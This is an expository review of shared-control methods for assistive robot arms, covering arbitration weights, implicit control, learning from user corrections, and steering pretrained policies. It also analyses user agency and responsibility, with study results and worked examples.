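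A user of a system like this could ask for something that no value of α expresses, such as keeping clear of the full glass. But as with the good tea leaves, users will leave out what seems too obvious to mention, and the language model has to guess the rest.

A command to stop is harder to misinterpret. During data collection for the feeding robot in *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), six participants used a button to control the spoon, which moved towards the mouth while they held the button down and stopped when they let go. A control like this works even when the user's goal is missing from the software's list, because stopping doesn't depend on identifying what went wrong. It doesn't specify what the robot should do instead, though, and some users can't hold a button down. For them, stopping the robot with a tap or a sound may be safer.

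### Is implicit control really control?

The finished WAFFLE robot does not use the button. Its software predicts how many seconds remain until the next bite, using signals from the user's glasses and throat microphone. If the prediction is more than a threshold τ, the robot stops. Otherwise, it moves closer. The user sets τ beforehand by choosing an "assertiveness" level from 1 to 5. If the software predicts a bite in five seconds, the robot stops when τ is four seconds and moves closer when τ is six. The researchers added this setting because the participants who used the button had differed in how assertively they fed themselves.

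Gupta and colleagues call this implicit control, in which a robot acts by itself but adjusts to the user's natural behaviour. Their other example, CRAFTT, uses a camera to track facial expressions, head movements and gaze as signs of comfort, and adjusts how fast the robot brings food and how far from the face it stops. Of the 26 people without impairments who tried it, one preferred it to a robot that didn't adjust because it was faster, and another because it was slower. Both could be right because the system had adapted differently to each of them, whereas a single default would have suited at most one.

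Gupta and colleagues interpret the sense of control as the perception that one's behaviour meaningfully influences the robot. Influence is weaker than control. For example, people influence an automatic door by walking up to it, but they can't keep it shut while they stand there. Users have control in the sense of user agency only if they can deliberately change the result, so they need to know what effect each behaviour has and be able to produce that behaviour when they choose.

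WAFFLE partly meets this standard. Diners know that chewing and talking hold the robot back, and one of the two participants with motor impairments said that it stopped when they wanted it to. But a diner who wants a pause has to find a way to signal that. One participant complained that delaying the robot meant "coming up with something", and some felt they had to stay "unnaturally still". A few preferred another method that brought the food when they opened their mouths, because the signal was explicit. CRAFTT gives users less control. One participant felt able to stop it "with my reactions", but many couldn't explain how their behaviour affected it. If the robot slows down because someone winces at a sour grape, that person has influenced it without meaning to.

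Implicit control also depends on software that can interpret the user's bodily signals. WAFFLE was trained on data from 14 people without motor impairments, who were strapped into a wheelchair to restrict their movement. Two people with impairments then used it successfully at home, but facial paralysis or involuntary head movements could make the signals misleading. When the software failed to detect that one participant was still chewing, the participant had to watch the robot more closely, which offset some of the effort saved.

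Implicit control makes the most sense for small, frequent decisions, such as when to offer each bite, because signaling every one is tiring and interrupts conversation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers can combine implicit control with an explicit safety override. A diner can then leave the timing to the robot and still refuse a bite without having to pretend to chew.

### The costs and limits of adjusting

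Adjusting the level of help takes some of the effort that the help is meant to save. Ten minutes of tuning is a lot for a single reach, but the software saved about that much time on one batch of popcorn in the 2024 study of wheelchair users, so tuning is worthwhile if the setting lasts. Gopinath and colleagues point out that it may not, because a degenerative disease can increase the need for help and rehabilitation can reduce it. Controllers that set α automatically from the entropy of the goal probabilities avoid the effort of tuning, but they respond to the software's uncertainty rather than the user's wishes. Jain and Argall's adjustable maximum combines the two approaches by letting the user set a limit once and varying α automatically below it.

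People may also stay close to the initial setting. This may have happened in the dial study, where Gopinath and colleagues started participants at the middle preset. They took it as a sign that optimal settings exist when everyone settled on one, but people also stop adjusting when they are bored or when the help is good enough. A fairer test would start the same person once from very little help and once from a great deal. The final setting would probably reflect a preference if both searches ended in the same place, and would depend heavily on the designer's choice of default if they didn't.

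A more basic limit is that adjusting how much the software helps doesn't change how it helps. In the earlier example, the software steered straight past a full glass when the user would have preferred a detour. Turning α down doesn't make the software plan the detour, but only gives the user more control to steer around the glass themselves, which is the work they wanted to hand over. Gopinath and colleagues' three numbers have the same limitation, because they control only the point at which help starts and how strong it gets.

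Setting a separate weight for each direction of movement would partly solve this. The user could keep control of sideways movement, since the glass is to the side, and leave the height and the wrist to the software. Telling the software to avoid full glasses would solve the problem more directly, if it can recognise them. A dial controls only how much the software helps, so users also need some control over what it does.

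### Who is responsible when control shifts?

Suppose a user sets α, the level of help, to 0.6 and the arm spills hot tea on a guest. The user chose that level and gave some of the commands, the software supplied the rest, and the manufacturer decided what the software would do at 0.6. The arm carried out a blend of these commands that neither the user nor the software had specified.

Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, reviewed 42 papers on robots whose level of autonomy changes during use. They ask who should be accountable when control may shift unexpectedly, and note that few studies, if any, had connected such robots with responsibility. The reviewed papers contained almost no qualitative evidence about how people experience these robots.

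Recording α and both commands would help investigators reconstruct who or what moved the arm. If the robot raises α by itself, the user may not know that control has shifted, as they would if they had turned a knob. That is a reason to prefer user-set autonomy, but setting the level doesn't make the user responsible for everything that follows. Choosing a level of help isn't the same as approving each movement, particularly for someone who can't use the arm without help.

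Responsibility also depends on being able to intervene. Reinmund and colleagues cite Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", which is that the more reliable an automated system becomes, the less likely its operators are to notice a problem and take over in time. A user who has sensibly turned up the help on a reliable arm may struggle to catch its rare mistakes. The manufacturer could still argue that the user accepted the risk, since the user had a knob to adjust the help. That argument is weakest when the arm is still on its default setting, because the manufacturer chose that setting.

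## Can the robot learn its user's preferences?

The software has to learn that its user wants a detour around a full glass before it will plan one. Researchers have tried to teach robots what users mean by their joystick movements and what users want the robot to optimise. Both approaches need some information from the user, and providing it takes the most effort for people who find the arm hard to control.

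### Latent actions

A user has to switch modes many times to make a robot cut off a piece of tofu and stab it with a fork. *Learning latent actions to control assistive robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) replaces the modes with movements that suit the task. Near the tofu, the robot might stab when the user pushes the joystick one way and cut when they push it another way.

The software learns these movements from demonstrations, in which someone guides the arm by hand through reaching, cutting and scooping. It trains two neural networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses each movement of the arm's seven joints into two numbers, one for each axis of the joystick. This pair of numbers is called a latent action. The decoder tries to reconstruct the movement from the latent action and the arm's current position. After training, the joystick supplies the two numbers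 and the decoder turns them into motion.

Two numbers can't describe everything that seven joints can do, so the same push has to mean different things in different places. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, also make its meaning depend on the goal probabilities. While the software is unsure which dish the user wants, left and right move the fork between dishes. Once it is confident that the user wants the tofu, it holds the fork there, and left and right make fine adjustments such as tilting the fork to cut. The arm executes the usual blend, with the decoded movement in place of the user's command:

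a_out = α·a_robot + (1 − α)·φ(z, x, b)

Here φ is the decoder, z is the joystick input, x is the arm's position and b is the set of goal probabilities.

This could trap a user who changes their mind. If the software has inferred with high confidence that the user wants the left cup, every push of the joystick may produce a small adjustment at the left cup. The user then can't move towards the right cup. They also can't give the software evidence that they want it, because the software infers the goal from the decoded movement.

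Jeon and colleagues prevent this by adding an entropy term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = ‖a − φ(z, x, b)‖² + λ·Σ_g p(g)·log p(g)

The first term is the error in reconstructing a demonstrated movement a. In the second term, p(g) is roughly the share of joystick inputs that would move the arm towards goal g in the current situation. With two cups, the sum is −0.69 if half the inputs lead to each cup and −0.33 if 90% lead to one cup. Training minimises the loss, so it favours a decoder that lets the user reach both cups with the joystick, and λ sets the trade-off between this and reconstruction accuracy.

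In a test of the entropy term, simulated users steered towards one coffee cup and switched to another after three, six or nine steps. Users who switched late could get away from the first cup only when the term was included. The simulated users steered almost perfectly after switching, so the test doesn't show that a real person would also manage to get away.

### What people made of it

In one of several studies by Losey and colleagues, eleven non-disabled people used latent actions to make a mock apple pie, which involved pouring, stirring and putting containers away. The robot had learned from less than seven minutes of demonstrations. Participants finished faster and with less joystick input than when they switched between moving and turning the robot's hand. They also found the task easier but did not clearly prefer latent actions.

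Jeon and colleagues then asked ten students to cut tofu and to stab a marshmallow, scoop it through icing and dip it in rice. The students tried conventional control and latent actions, each with and without shared control. They were fastest with both latent actions and shared control. With shared control but not latent actions, they kept the fork in its stabbing position even to scoop the icing.

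Only two disabled people took part in this research. They were men aged 28 and 42 who needed help with eating and had used robot arms for three and two years, respectively. Because of the pandemic, they operated the laboratory's robot from home with an on-screen joystick and two camera views. Each of them took more than five minutes on a similar marshmallow dessert with controls like those on their own robot arms, and less than two minutes with latent actions and shared control.

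The saving is impressive because both men had years of practice with the slower kind of control. But the test combined latent actions with shared control, so it can't show how much each contributed. The robot had also learned from demonstrations of similar eating tasks, whereas at home a user will eventually want to do something nobody demonstrated.

If nobody has shown the robot how to push a napkin aside, the joystick may have no direction that does it. Losey and colleagues suggest that the user return to conventional control for a new task, which also gives the robot a demonstration to learn from. They warn that retraining could interfere with movements the robot has already learned. Whoever gives the demonstrations partly decides what the user can do with the arm, so it matters whether that person is the user, a caregiver or an engineer.

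### A personal mapping from joystick to motion

Training works equally well whether pushing the joystick right cuts the tofu or stabs it, but the user may prefer one. One of the two disabled men said he wasn't sure at first what the joystick directions meant, but they became intuitive after a minute or two of practice.

In *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, Li, Losey and colleagues (2020) have the robot make a movement and ask the user which joystick input they would expect to produce it. They use the answers to train a small network that translates the user's input before it reaches the decoder.

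Users don't want to answer hundreds of such questions, so the method supplements their answers with three assumptions: pushing the joystick twice as far should move the hand twice as far, pushing the opposite way should undo a movement, and the same push should cause similar movements in nearby positions. In simulations with 10 to 20 answers, a network that used any one of these assumptions did about twice as well as one that used none.

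Ten volunteers answered 7 questions before steering around an obstacle, 10 before pouring, and 30 before reaching for a cup and pouring from it. They were faster and reversed the joystick less often with the personalised mapping than with the original. They also did better with it than with a mapping trained on their answers alone, which left some people stuck because no input moved the arm in the direction they wanted.

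A personalised joystick mapping seems well suited to people with motor impairments, who differ more than other users in how they can move a joystick. However, the assumption that pushing the stick the opposite way undoes a movement helps only if the user can push it both ways. The two disabled men didn't try the personalised mapping because there wasn't time.

### Learning from a push

A better mapping makes it easier to steer around the glass, but the robot's objective still doesn't penalise going straight past it. In a separate project, *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) change what the robot optimises by learning from people who push the arm while it is moving. Most robots give way to a push and then return to their original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot's objective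 is wrong.

The robot scores a path by adding up its features, such as how far it stays from a glass, each multiplied by a weight. The user knows the right weights and the robot has only an estimate, θ̂. This makes the problem a simplified assistance game. When the user pushes, the software bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the user wanted. It then updates the weights:

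θ̂_new = θ̂ + η·[Φ(user's path) − Φ(robot's path)]

Φ is the list of feature scores for a path, and η is the learning rate. A feature gains weight if the user's path scores higher on it than the robot's did. The robot then plans a new path with the updated weights.

Suppose there are two features, clearance from the glass and closeness to the table, each scored from 0 to 1. The robot gives no weight to the glass, so the user pushes its hand sideways. The push also lifts the hand slightly by accident. With η = 0.5:

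| | Clearance from the glass | Closeness to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's path | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| User's path | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Old weight | 0 | 0.50 |
| New weight | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The robot has learned to keep away from the glass, but it has also learned, wrongly, that the user cares less about staying low. To avoid this, Losey and colleagues propose changing only the weight of the feature that the person most probably meant to correct, which in practice is roughly the feature that changed most. The new weights would be 0.20 and 0.50. But someone who wants to change two things has to make two corrections.

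Learning weights is more useful than copying the corrected path because the weights also apply in other situations. A robot that has learned to avoid one glass will avoid the next one too. In a user study with a Kinova arm, participants managed to teach the robot partway through a task and preferred robots that learned over ones that didn't.

The rule assumes that each correction can be understood on its own. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes interpreting several together. For example, someone might push the arm up over an obstacle and then back down, and either push alone would suggest the wrong height.

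Many people who need a robot arm can't push one, and the effort of correcting it would be a problem even if they could do so by other means. The model assumes that users want a good path but also want to avoid effort, so they correct a mistake only when the improvement is worth it. Someone who finds every correction tiring will put up with worse mistakes, and the robot will learn less from that person.

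### Learning from overrides

Someone who can't push the arm can still override it with a joystick. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) presents ILSA, a system that learns from these overrides after every use. It starts with 50 simulated movements per task, generated by simple rules. During use, the robot makes the software's movement if it is within 60° of the user's command. Otherwise the robot pauses briefly, then follows the user's command if the user keeps pushing the joystick the same way.

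In one task, users had to take a cup of cereal from under a shelf and pour it into a bowl on top. The simulated movements didn't include a shelf, so at first the robot lifted the cup straight into it and the user had to steer back down. Copying this recording would teach the robot to repeat both the mistake and the correction, so ILSA replaces them with a straight line from where the mistaken movement began to where the user stopped overriding the robot. This is a sensible guess in the cereal task, but if the user had steered in a curve around an obstacle, the straight line could go through it.

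Training a neural network on a few new recordings can also make it lose what it learned earlier. To limit this, ILSA retrains only part of its network and has the network predict a movement both with and without the user's command. ILSA trains the prediction that uses the command on the new recordings alone, and continues to train the other prediction on the simulated movements as well.

Twenty people with no experience operating robots tested the system with a two-stick game controller. All of them used direct teleoperation. Half also used ILSA, and the other half used a version of the software that never learned. Each person did the cereal task and a second task, putting a pill bottle in a drawer, four times with each method.

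With ILSA, the average time fell from 92 to 48 seconds in the cereal task and from 82 to 53 seconds in the pill bottle task. By the fourth attempt, people using ILSA were significantly faster than people using the version that didn't learn, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. Averaged over all four attempts, ILSA was 13% faster than direct teleoperation in the cereal task and 51% faster in the pill bottle task. Participants felt significantly more in control with ILSA than with direct teleoperation in the pill bottle task, but not in the cereal task.

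These results show that a robot can learn from a handful of overrides, but they are weaker evidence that it can learn preferences, because no user wants the cup to hit the shelf. ILSA mostly corrected the robot's incompetence rather than its misalignment, and a camera that detected the shelf might have done the same. A harder test would be whether the robot can learn two users' opposite preferences about the same movement.

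### Starting from other people's preferences

People can have far more preferences about household chores than a robot could learn from four attempts. For example, one person loads a dishwasher by size and another by material. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) presents BLR-HAC, a method that combines a large model of many people's preferences with a small one that adapts quickly to one person.

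In the simulated chore, a person picks up an object, the robot decides where to put it, and the person moves it if the robot is wrong. A transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, first trains on placements generated from 1,000 simulated preferences. It learns to turn a person's recent choices into a grid of scores, one for each pairing of object and location.

A simple linear model then adjusts the grid. If the robot puts a mug on the top shelf and the user moves it to the bottom one, the mug's score for the top shelf falls by a fixed amount and its score for the bottom shelf rises by the same amount. If the robot chose the right shelf, the scores stay the same. The update after a push applies the same idea to paths.

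Before any adjustment, the robot gets a much larger share of placements right with the pretrained model than with a simpler one. The last row is the average score for choosing a free location at random.

| | 5 objects | 10 objects | 25 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | 77% | 67% | 41% |
| Pretrained linear model | 67% | 52% | 29% |
| Random free location | 46% | 29% | 15% |

Over 20 rounds of corrections, BLR-HAC did about as well as a continually retrained transformer. But with 25 objects and 25 locations, each BLR-HAC update took 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for the transformer, so the robot can learn between one dish and the next without making the user wait.

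Newman and colleagues also tested changing preferences by replacing the simulated person's preference after ten rounds without telling the robot. Every method got worse, but BLR-HAC declined the least. With 25 objects, BLR-HAC then recovered more slowly than the retrained transformer, probably because the transformer made better use of the additional data. In a thesis that includes this work, Newman argues that working with a robot can change what people want, a change that a questionnaire completed beforehand would miss.

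These tests of BLR-HAC used simulated people, who corrected every mistake at once and never made one of their own. A wheelchair user who can't lift a plate to another shelf would need some other way to correct the robot, and might not bother for a small mistake. Newman and colleagues say the robot can still learn from users whose preferences are unlike those in the training data, but these users would have to make more corrections. Disabled people may well be among these users if the data come mostly from people without disabilities.

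Another limitation of the grid is that a correction to one blue mug changes only that mug's scores. Newman's thesis compares this approach with scoring qualities of objects, such as colour or material. In simulation, what the robot learned about qualities carried over to new objects when the person's preferences followed those qualities, but scoring each object separately worked better when they didn't. A robot therefore needs features that match the reasons for the user's choices, but a designer can't know all of those reasons in advance.

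### When the robot lacks the right feature

Suppose the only feature the robot considers is its hand's distance from the table, and the user pushes the arm to keep a cup upright. Each push also moves the hand slightly up or down. The ordinary update treats these accidental movements as preferences about distance, so the weight on distance keeps changing and the arm wavers. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on a real arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

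Their remedy is to check whether a correction makes sense in terms of the features the robot has. If the user wanted to lower the hand, they would push it straight down. A hard sideways push that lowers it slightly is a very inefficient way to do that, so the user probably wanted something else. The software measures this with

β̂ = k / [2λ·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the user's push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the features in the same way, k is the number of dimensions in a push and λ is the penalty on effort. If the user pushes with a strength of 5 where 1 would have been enough, the difference in brackets is 24. If they push with a strength of 1.1, the difference is 0.21 and β̂ is more than a hundred times as high. Zurek and colleagues later used a similar measure to detect unknown goals.

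The software converts β̂ into a number w between 0 and 1, which is higher when one of its features probably explains the correction. It then multiplies the usual update by w. If w were 0.1 in the earlier example, the push would raise the weight on the glass by 0.02 instead of 0.20. The robot still hasn't learned what the user wants, but it is less likely to learn something false.

The method can also dismiss valid corrections. Bobu and colleagues calibrated w on pushes by people who had been given a particular feature to correct. As with unknown goals, the software could misclassify the effects of a tremor as a missing feature and dismiss the correction. Bobu and Peng say in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that telling a missing feature from noisy input remains difficult. More data would help, but a robot that must react during a task has only a few corrections to work with.

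The robot can also attribute a correction to the wrong feature. If the user pushes the arm away from a glass because it is full, the robot's feature for clearance from glasses fully accounts for the push. The robot will then avoid empty glasses as well, which wastes time, and it will have no sign of the error until the user pushes the arm back towards an empty glass.

When the software detects a missing feature, Bobu and Peng suggest it could ignore the correction, learn from it in proportion to its confidence, or stop and ask the person to teach it the feature. The person can do this with a "feature trace". To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they start the robot's hand next to the laptop and move it away. This takes much less effort than labelling many positions with numbers. A user who can't move the arm by hand would have to drive it with the joystick or ask a caregiver to move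 it.

### Users who learn too

Users adapt to the robot while it is learning about them. Li and colleagues counted joystick reversals partly as a sign that someone was still adapting to the controls. This adaptation can mislead the robot. In the bubble-popping game that Aronson and Short studied, many players left the details to the software, and a robot learning from them might infer that they had no preference about those details.

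A drop in overrides is similarly ambiguous. The robot may have learned the user's preferences, the user may have found a way around its usual behavior, or the user may be tired. The robot could test which explanation is right by occasionally offering a choice between two paths, although each question takes the user some effort to answer.

Learning from corrections works poorly for users who enjoy steering. After an override, ILSA learns to head straight for the point where the user stopped overriding it, so that they won't have to intervene next time. A user who overrode the robot because they wanted to drive would teach it to leave them less to do.

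The reward function that Losey and colleagues use for learning from pushes has the same assumption built in, because it always penalizes the user's effort. They mention that effort could be another feature with its own weight. If the robot could learn that weight and the weight could be positive, it could discover that a user likes to steer. It would need evidence other than corrections to the path, such as how often the user turns the help down when the robot is doing everything right.

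## Can users steer a robot that runs a pretrained policy?

Teaching a robot through corrections takes effort, and the robot learns only the tasks its user has corrected it on. A pretrained policy can attempt many tasks from the start because it has learned from other people's demonstrations. The most general kind, a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the grape in the drawer" and produces the arm's next movements.

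Such a policy needs no explicit goal set. In the simplest form of training, it adjusts itself to maximise

Σ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability it gives to the action a that a demonstrator took in situation s. The policy's implicit objective is therefore to act as the demonstrators did, which may not be what the present user wants. If the demonstrators all moved the robot's hand straight past a glass because their glasses were empty, the policy will probably go straight past a full one.

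Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 34 papers on generative AI and judged its use in shared control "not yet mature", partly because the policies are still brittle. Users can steer these policies with language or by acting on the robot's movements directly. Language is convenient, but some policies accept only one instruction, given at the start, and a request such as "a bit further from the glass" may not match any movement the policy has learned.

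### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into something resembling its training data by removing the noise in small steps. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use one to correct a user's commands. The software adds noise to each command and the model then removes it, which moves the command towards something a demonstrator might have done. After k steps of adding noise, the command is

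a_k = √ᾱ_k·a_user + √(1 − ᾱ_k)·ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as k rises. The designer sets γ, the fraction of the full noising process to run. The command is unchanged at γ = 0, while at γ = 1 noise replaces it entirely and the model produces a typical demonstrator's action. In between, as γ increases, the action follows the user's command less closely and the demonstrations more closely.

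Suppose half the demonstrators reached for a cup 45° to the left and half for one 45° to the right, with a standard deviation of 5° around each. The user pushes 30° to the right, towards a bottle that no demonstrator reached for. A perfectly trained model would change the command as follows.

| Noise added (standard deviation) | Average direction, if to the right | Chance of going left instead |
|---|---|---|
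| 2° | 32° | almost none |
| 5° | 37.5° | almost none |
| 20° | 44° | 8% |
| 50° | 45° | 33% |

With little noise, the user can still reach the bottle, but the model leaves most of a tremor uncorrected. With more noise, the hand goes to the right-hand cup, and with still more, it often goes to the wrong side. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the demonstrations include whatever the user wants.

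Every command passes through the model, which determines the robot's final action unless someone lowers γ. Letting go of the stick doesn't necessarily stop the robot. In a simulated task with γ = 0.2, a robot arm had to push a block into one of two zones, which the demonstrators had always done. When the simulated user gave no commands, the arm still pushed the block into a zone in about 93% of trials.

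The model helped real users. Seventeen people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad in a video game, and their success rate rose from 2% to 32% with its help. Fourteen others used a real robot arm to place a ring on one of two posts. With help, their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and they took about a third fewer steps.

### Acting only when every goal agrees

A fixed γ applies the same correction whether or not the user needs it. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, keep the diffusion model as a copilot but use its action only when that action is better than the user's for every possible goal. The software computes

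A = average over goals g of sign[Q_g(a_copilot) − Q_g(a_user)]

where Q_g scores an action for goal g. If A = 1, the copilot's action replaces the user's. Otherwise the robot does exactly what the user commanded.

When the two cups are the only listed goals, the software allows a push 30° to the right, because turning it to 45° would be worse for the left cup. The user can therefore reach the bottle even though it isn't a listed goal. But the software can override an action that is worse than another for both cups, such as a push at 60° towards a napkin or an attempt to stop. The user has final control only over actions that are sensible for at least one listed goal.

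A longer list of goals gives the user more freedom under this rule. Once the list includes the napkin, no other action is better for every goal than pushing straight towards the napkin. McMahan and colleagues also tested a version that uses the positions the robot could reach next as goals, instead of a real list. In a simulated reaching task, a user whose commands were often random hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 2.9 with this version and none with a copilot that was always active. McMahan and colleagues suggest that removing unlikely goals could improve the assistance, but this would also remove the protection for users who want one of those goals.

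Eight people tried the method in the spacecraft game, with 90 attempts per condition. They landed successfully 14% of the time alone, 68% with the constant copilot and 92% with the selective one. They felt that their inputs affected the spacecraft about as much with selective help as with none. But the software needs a reliable score for every action and goal. In the game, an expert program trained over millions of simulated steps provided these scores, which are much harder to obtain for a robot in a kitchen.

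### Asking before acting

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images using general knowledge, to choose the goal. If a user moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot, a system that considers only distance might choose the laptop, but the model can infer that the user wants the pot because people pour pasta into pots.

While the user drives the robot, one model lists plausible actions in the background and another picks the most likely one. The software runs the second model several times and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key press. If they accept, the robot carries out the action using a ready-made skill such as picking, pouring or pushing a door. Otherwise, the user keeps driving.

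The user therefore makes the final decision about what the robot does next with one key press, which even someone using a single switch could manage. The confirmation doesn't cover how the robot moves, so a user can approve "pick up the cup" and still get a path too close to the glass. For anything outside the skill library, the user must still teleoperate the robot directly.

Thirteen able-bodied people used Casper with a wheeled two-armed robot on three tasks. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials and took 219 seconds on average, compared with 76.4% and 256 seconds by direct teleoperation. Two older methods, which inferred the target object from distance or from the history of commands, succeeded in 40% and 45% of trials, even though they used Casper's prediction of the skill. This shows that general knowledge helps when a task follows common sense.

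The model's suggestions could be wrong when a user has an unusual reason for an action, such as putting the pasta jar by the laptop to order another one. Agreement between several runs offers little protection, because they all come from the same model and can share its assumptions. Users with unusual goals can reject each wrong suggestion, but they will get more of them than other users.

### Blending with a vision-language-action model

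Two systems from 2026 let users steer the same vision-language-action model, π0.5, without retraining it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combine its output with the user's command by classical blending and compare three rules for the arbitration weight α. Under "takeover", α drops to 0 whenever the user touches the controls. Under equal blending it is 0.5. The third rule depends on the angle θ between the two commands:

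α = 1/(1 + e^(−6·cos θ))

If the user pushes directly against the policy, α is 0.002 and the user has nearly all the control. α rises to 0.5 when the user pushes at right angles to the policy, 0.95 at 60° and 0.997 at 15°. A user who wants a bottle 15° to one side of the cup that the policy is heading for would therefore have almost no influence, and would have to push the hand backwards first and approach again. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that partial disagreement may need a better rule.

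Under all three rules, the policy has full control when the user lets go. With takeover, the user decides how the robot's hand moves for as long as they can keep steering, which is hard for someone who tires easily. The user can also open or close the gripper, and on the real robot the policy can't reverse this for five seconds.

Fourteen able-bodied people tried the methods in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup.

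| | Policy alone | Teleoperation | Angle rule | Equal blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Workload, real arm (0 to 100) | – | 53.8 | 41.2 | 38.5 | 36.2 |
| First choice, real arm | – | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The person and the policy together did far better than either alone, and users gave commands less than half the time. But teleoperation was unusually hard here because participants watched through a webcam and had only 50 seconds per attempt. Blending the user's and policy's commands equally (α = 0.5) didn't raise success in simulation, probably because one task required a long movement directly against the policy, which made the two commands cancel.

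Zhou and colleagues also visited a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robots and used his shoulders to move large joysticks. On the real arm, the shared methods cut his task times by 15.5% with the same success rate. He still ranked teleoperation first both in simulation and on the real arm, where he also found it the least work. He had no training with the shared methods and didn't know which one was active, so the robot may have been hard for him to predict. His choice resembles that of the wheelchair users who preferred the joystick for making popcorn.

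### Steering inside the policy

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) incorporates the user's command while the policy is still generating its movement. The user says what to do, and the policy makes the long reaching movements by itself. When the wrist camera shows the hand close to an object and the policy is about to open or close the gripper, the software suspends that action and prompts the user to take over. The user can also take over at any time by moving the joystick.

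During an intervention, the software treats the joystick command u as a noisy measurement of the movement a that the user intends:

p(a|u) ∝ p(u|a)·p(a)

Here p(a) is how likely the policy is to choose a movement by itself, and p(u|a) is a bell curve whose variance the designer sets. A small variance keeps the robot close to the user's command. If the policy's likely movements also formed a single bell curve, the result would be a weighted average, with the policy's share given by

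α = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_p²)

where σ_u² is the variance set for the user's command and σ_p² is the policy's own. With equal variances, α is 0.5. If the demonstrators all did much the same thing and σ_p² is only a tenth of σ_u², α rises to 0.91. The user thus has least influence where the demonstrators agreed most, which is also where an unusual want is hardest to express. Song and colleagues list as a limitation that the method assumes users' corrections lie within the range of movements the policy might make. They suggest detecting corrections that don't, and switching to direct teleoperation.

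Seventeen able-bodied novices used the system to tidy a table in five steps, such as putting a grape in a drawer and a pen in a cup. They completed 91.3% of the steps with the system and 96.3% with a joystick, while the policy alone completed 13.7%. They took slightly longer with the system than with the joystick (325 seconds against 306) but gave no input for 43.5% of that time. They rated the system easier to use and less work than the joystick, but significantly lower on trust and on an item labelled "Wanted", which Song and colleagues interpret as some loss of direct agency.

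One trial shows why trust might suffer. After opening the drawer, the user told the robot to put the grape in it, but the hand stayed at the drawer until the user pulled it away with the joystick. The correction worked because the policy could do the next step once the hand had moved. Song and colleagues warn that local corrections can't reliably fix a policy that has misunderstood the instruction.

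### A copilot trained in simulation

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, train software that only corrects the user and can't do the task by itself. It adds a small adjustment to each command:

executed command = user's command + s × correction

where s limits the size of the correction. To train it, they build a simulated copy of the robot and the task, along with a stand-in for the human. The stand-in replays short stretches of real commands, recorded in less than five minutes, with random disturbances added. The copilot practises with it by trial and error. It earns a reward when the task succeeds and loses points for dropping the object, pressing too hard or making large corrections.

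Engineers wrote a separate objective for each of this copilot's tasks instead of training it to imitate demonstrators, so it can help tighten a nut but has no training in loosening one. The user decides where the hand goes and when it grasps. Each correction is limited, so the user can move the hand away from an unwanted target, but can't turn off corrections for individual commands. When a peg is near a hole, the copilot finishes inserting it by itself, which would be unwelcome to a user who was only checking the fit.

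Sixteen male students tested the copilot by moving a small replica of the robot arm. Twelve novices fitted gears and pegs, and four experienced operators tightened nuts. Success rates were higher with the copilot on all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nuts, and participants reported a lower workload.

In simulation, Sha and colleagues also tested a diffusion copilot in the style of Yoneda and colleagues. A skilled simulated operator completed 61% of the nut task alone, 28% with the diffusion copilot and 74% with the corrective copilot. The diffusion copilot had learned from successful attempts, so pulling commands towards good demonstrations can make a competent user worse.

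The stand-in needs only five minutes of recorded commands, so a person with a tremor could supply them, and the copilot would then practise on that person's own style of steering. But nobody in the study had a motor impairment, and most people who need an assistive robot couldn't use a replica arm. Sha and colleagues also note that people may steer differently once the copilot is helping, which the recordings can't show.

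### From missing goals to rare ones

Broad training reduces the missing-goal problem because any goal in the data starts with a probability above zero, but a policy may still behave for some time as if a rare goal were missing. Suppose 1% of demonstrators reached for the bottle and the rest divided equally between the cups, so the bottle's probability starts at 0.01. If the software infers goals by the usual model with β = 2, and the right-hand cup is 15° from the bottle, each push straight at the bottle multiplies its probability relative to that cup's by only 1.07. The user would need about 57 pushes to make the two equally probable, or fewer if the angle between them widened as the hand approached.

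Pretraining also makes it harder to find out which goals are missing. An engineer can read a list of three cups and notice that the bottle is missing, but nobody can tell which goals a neural network covers by inspecting it. The network produces a movement in every situation, including ones unlike anything in its training.

Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly π0.5 failed when they changed something that wouldn't matter to a person. In simulation, the policy had to put a packet of cream cheese in a basket. It did well when the packet was near its usual place, but success dropped to 23% when they moved the packet by 15 centimetres or more. With an expert user steering, success stayed above 93%. People can evidently make up for a gap in the training when the goal is still ordinary.

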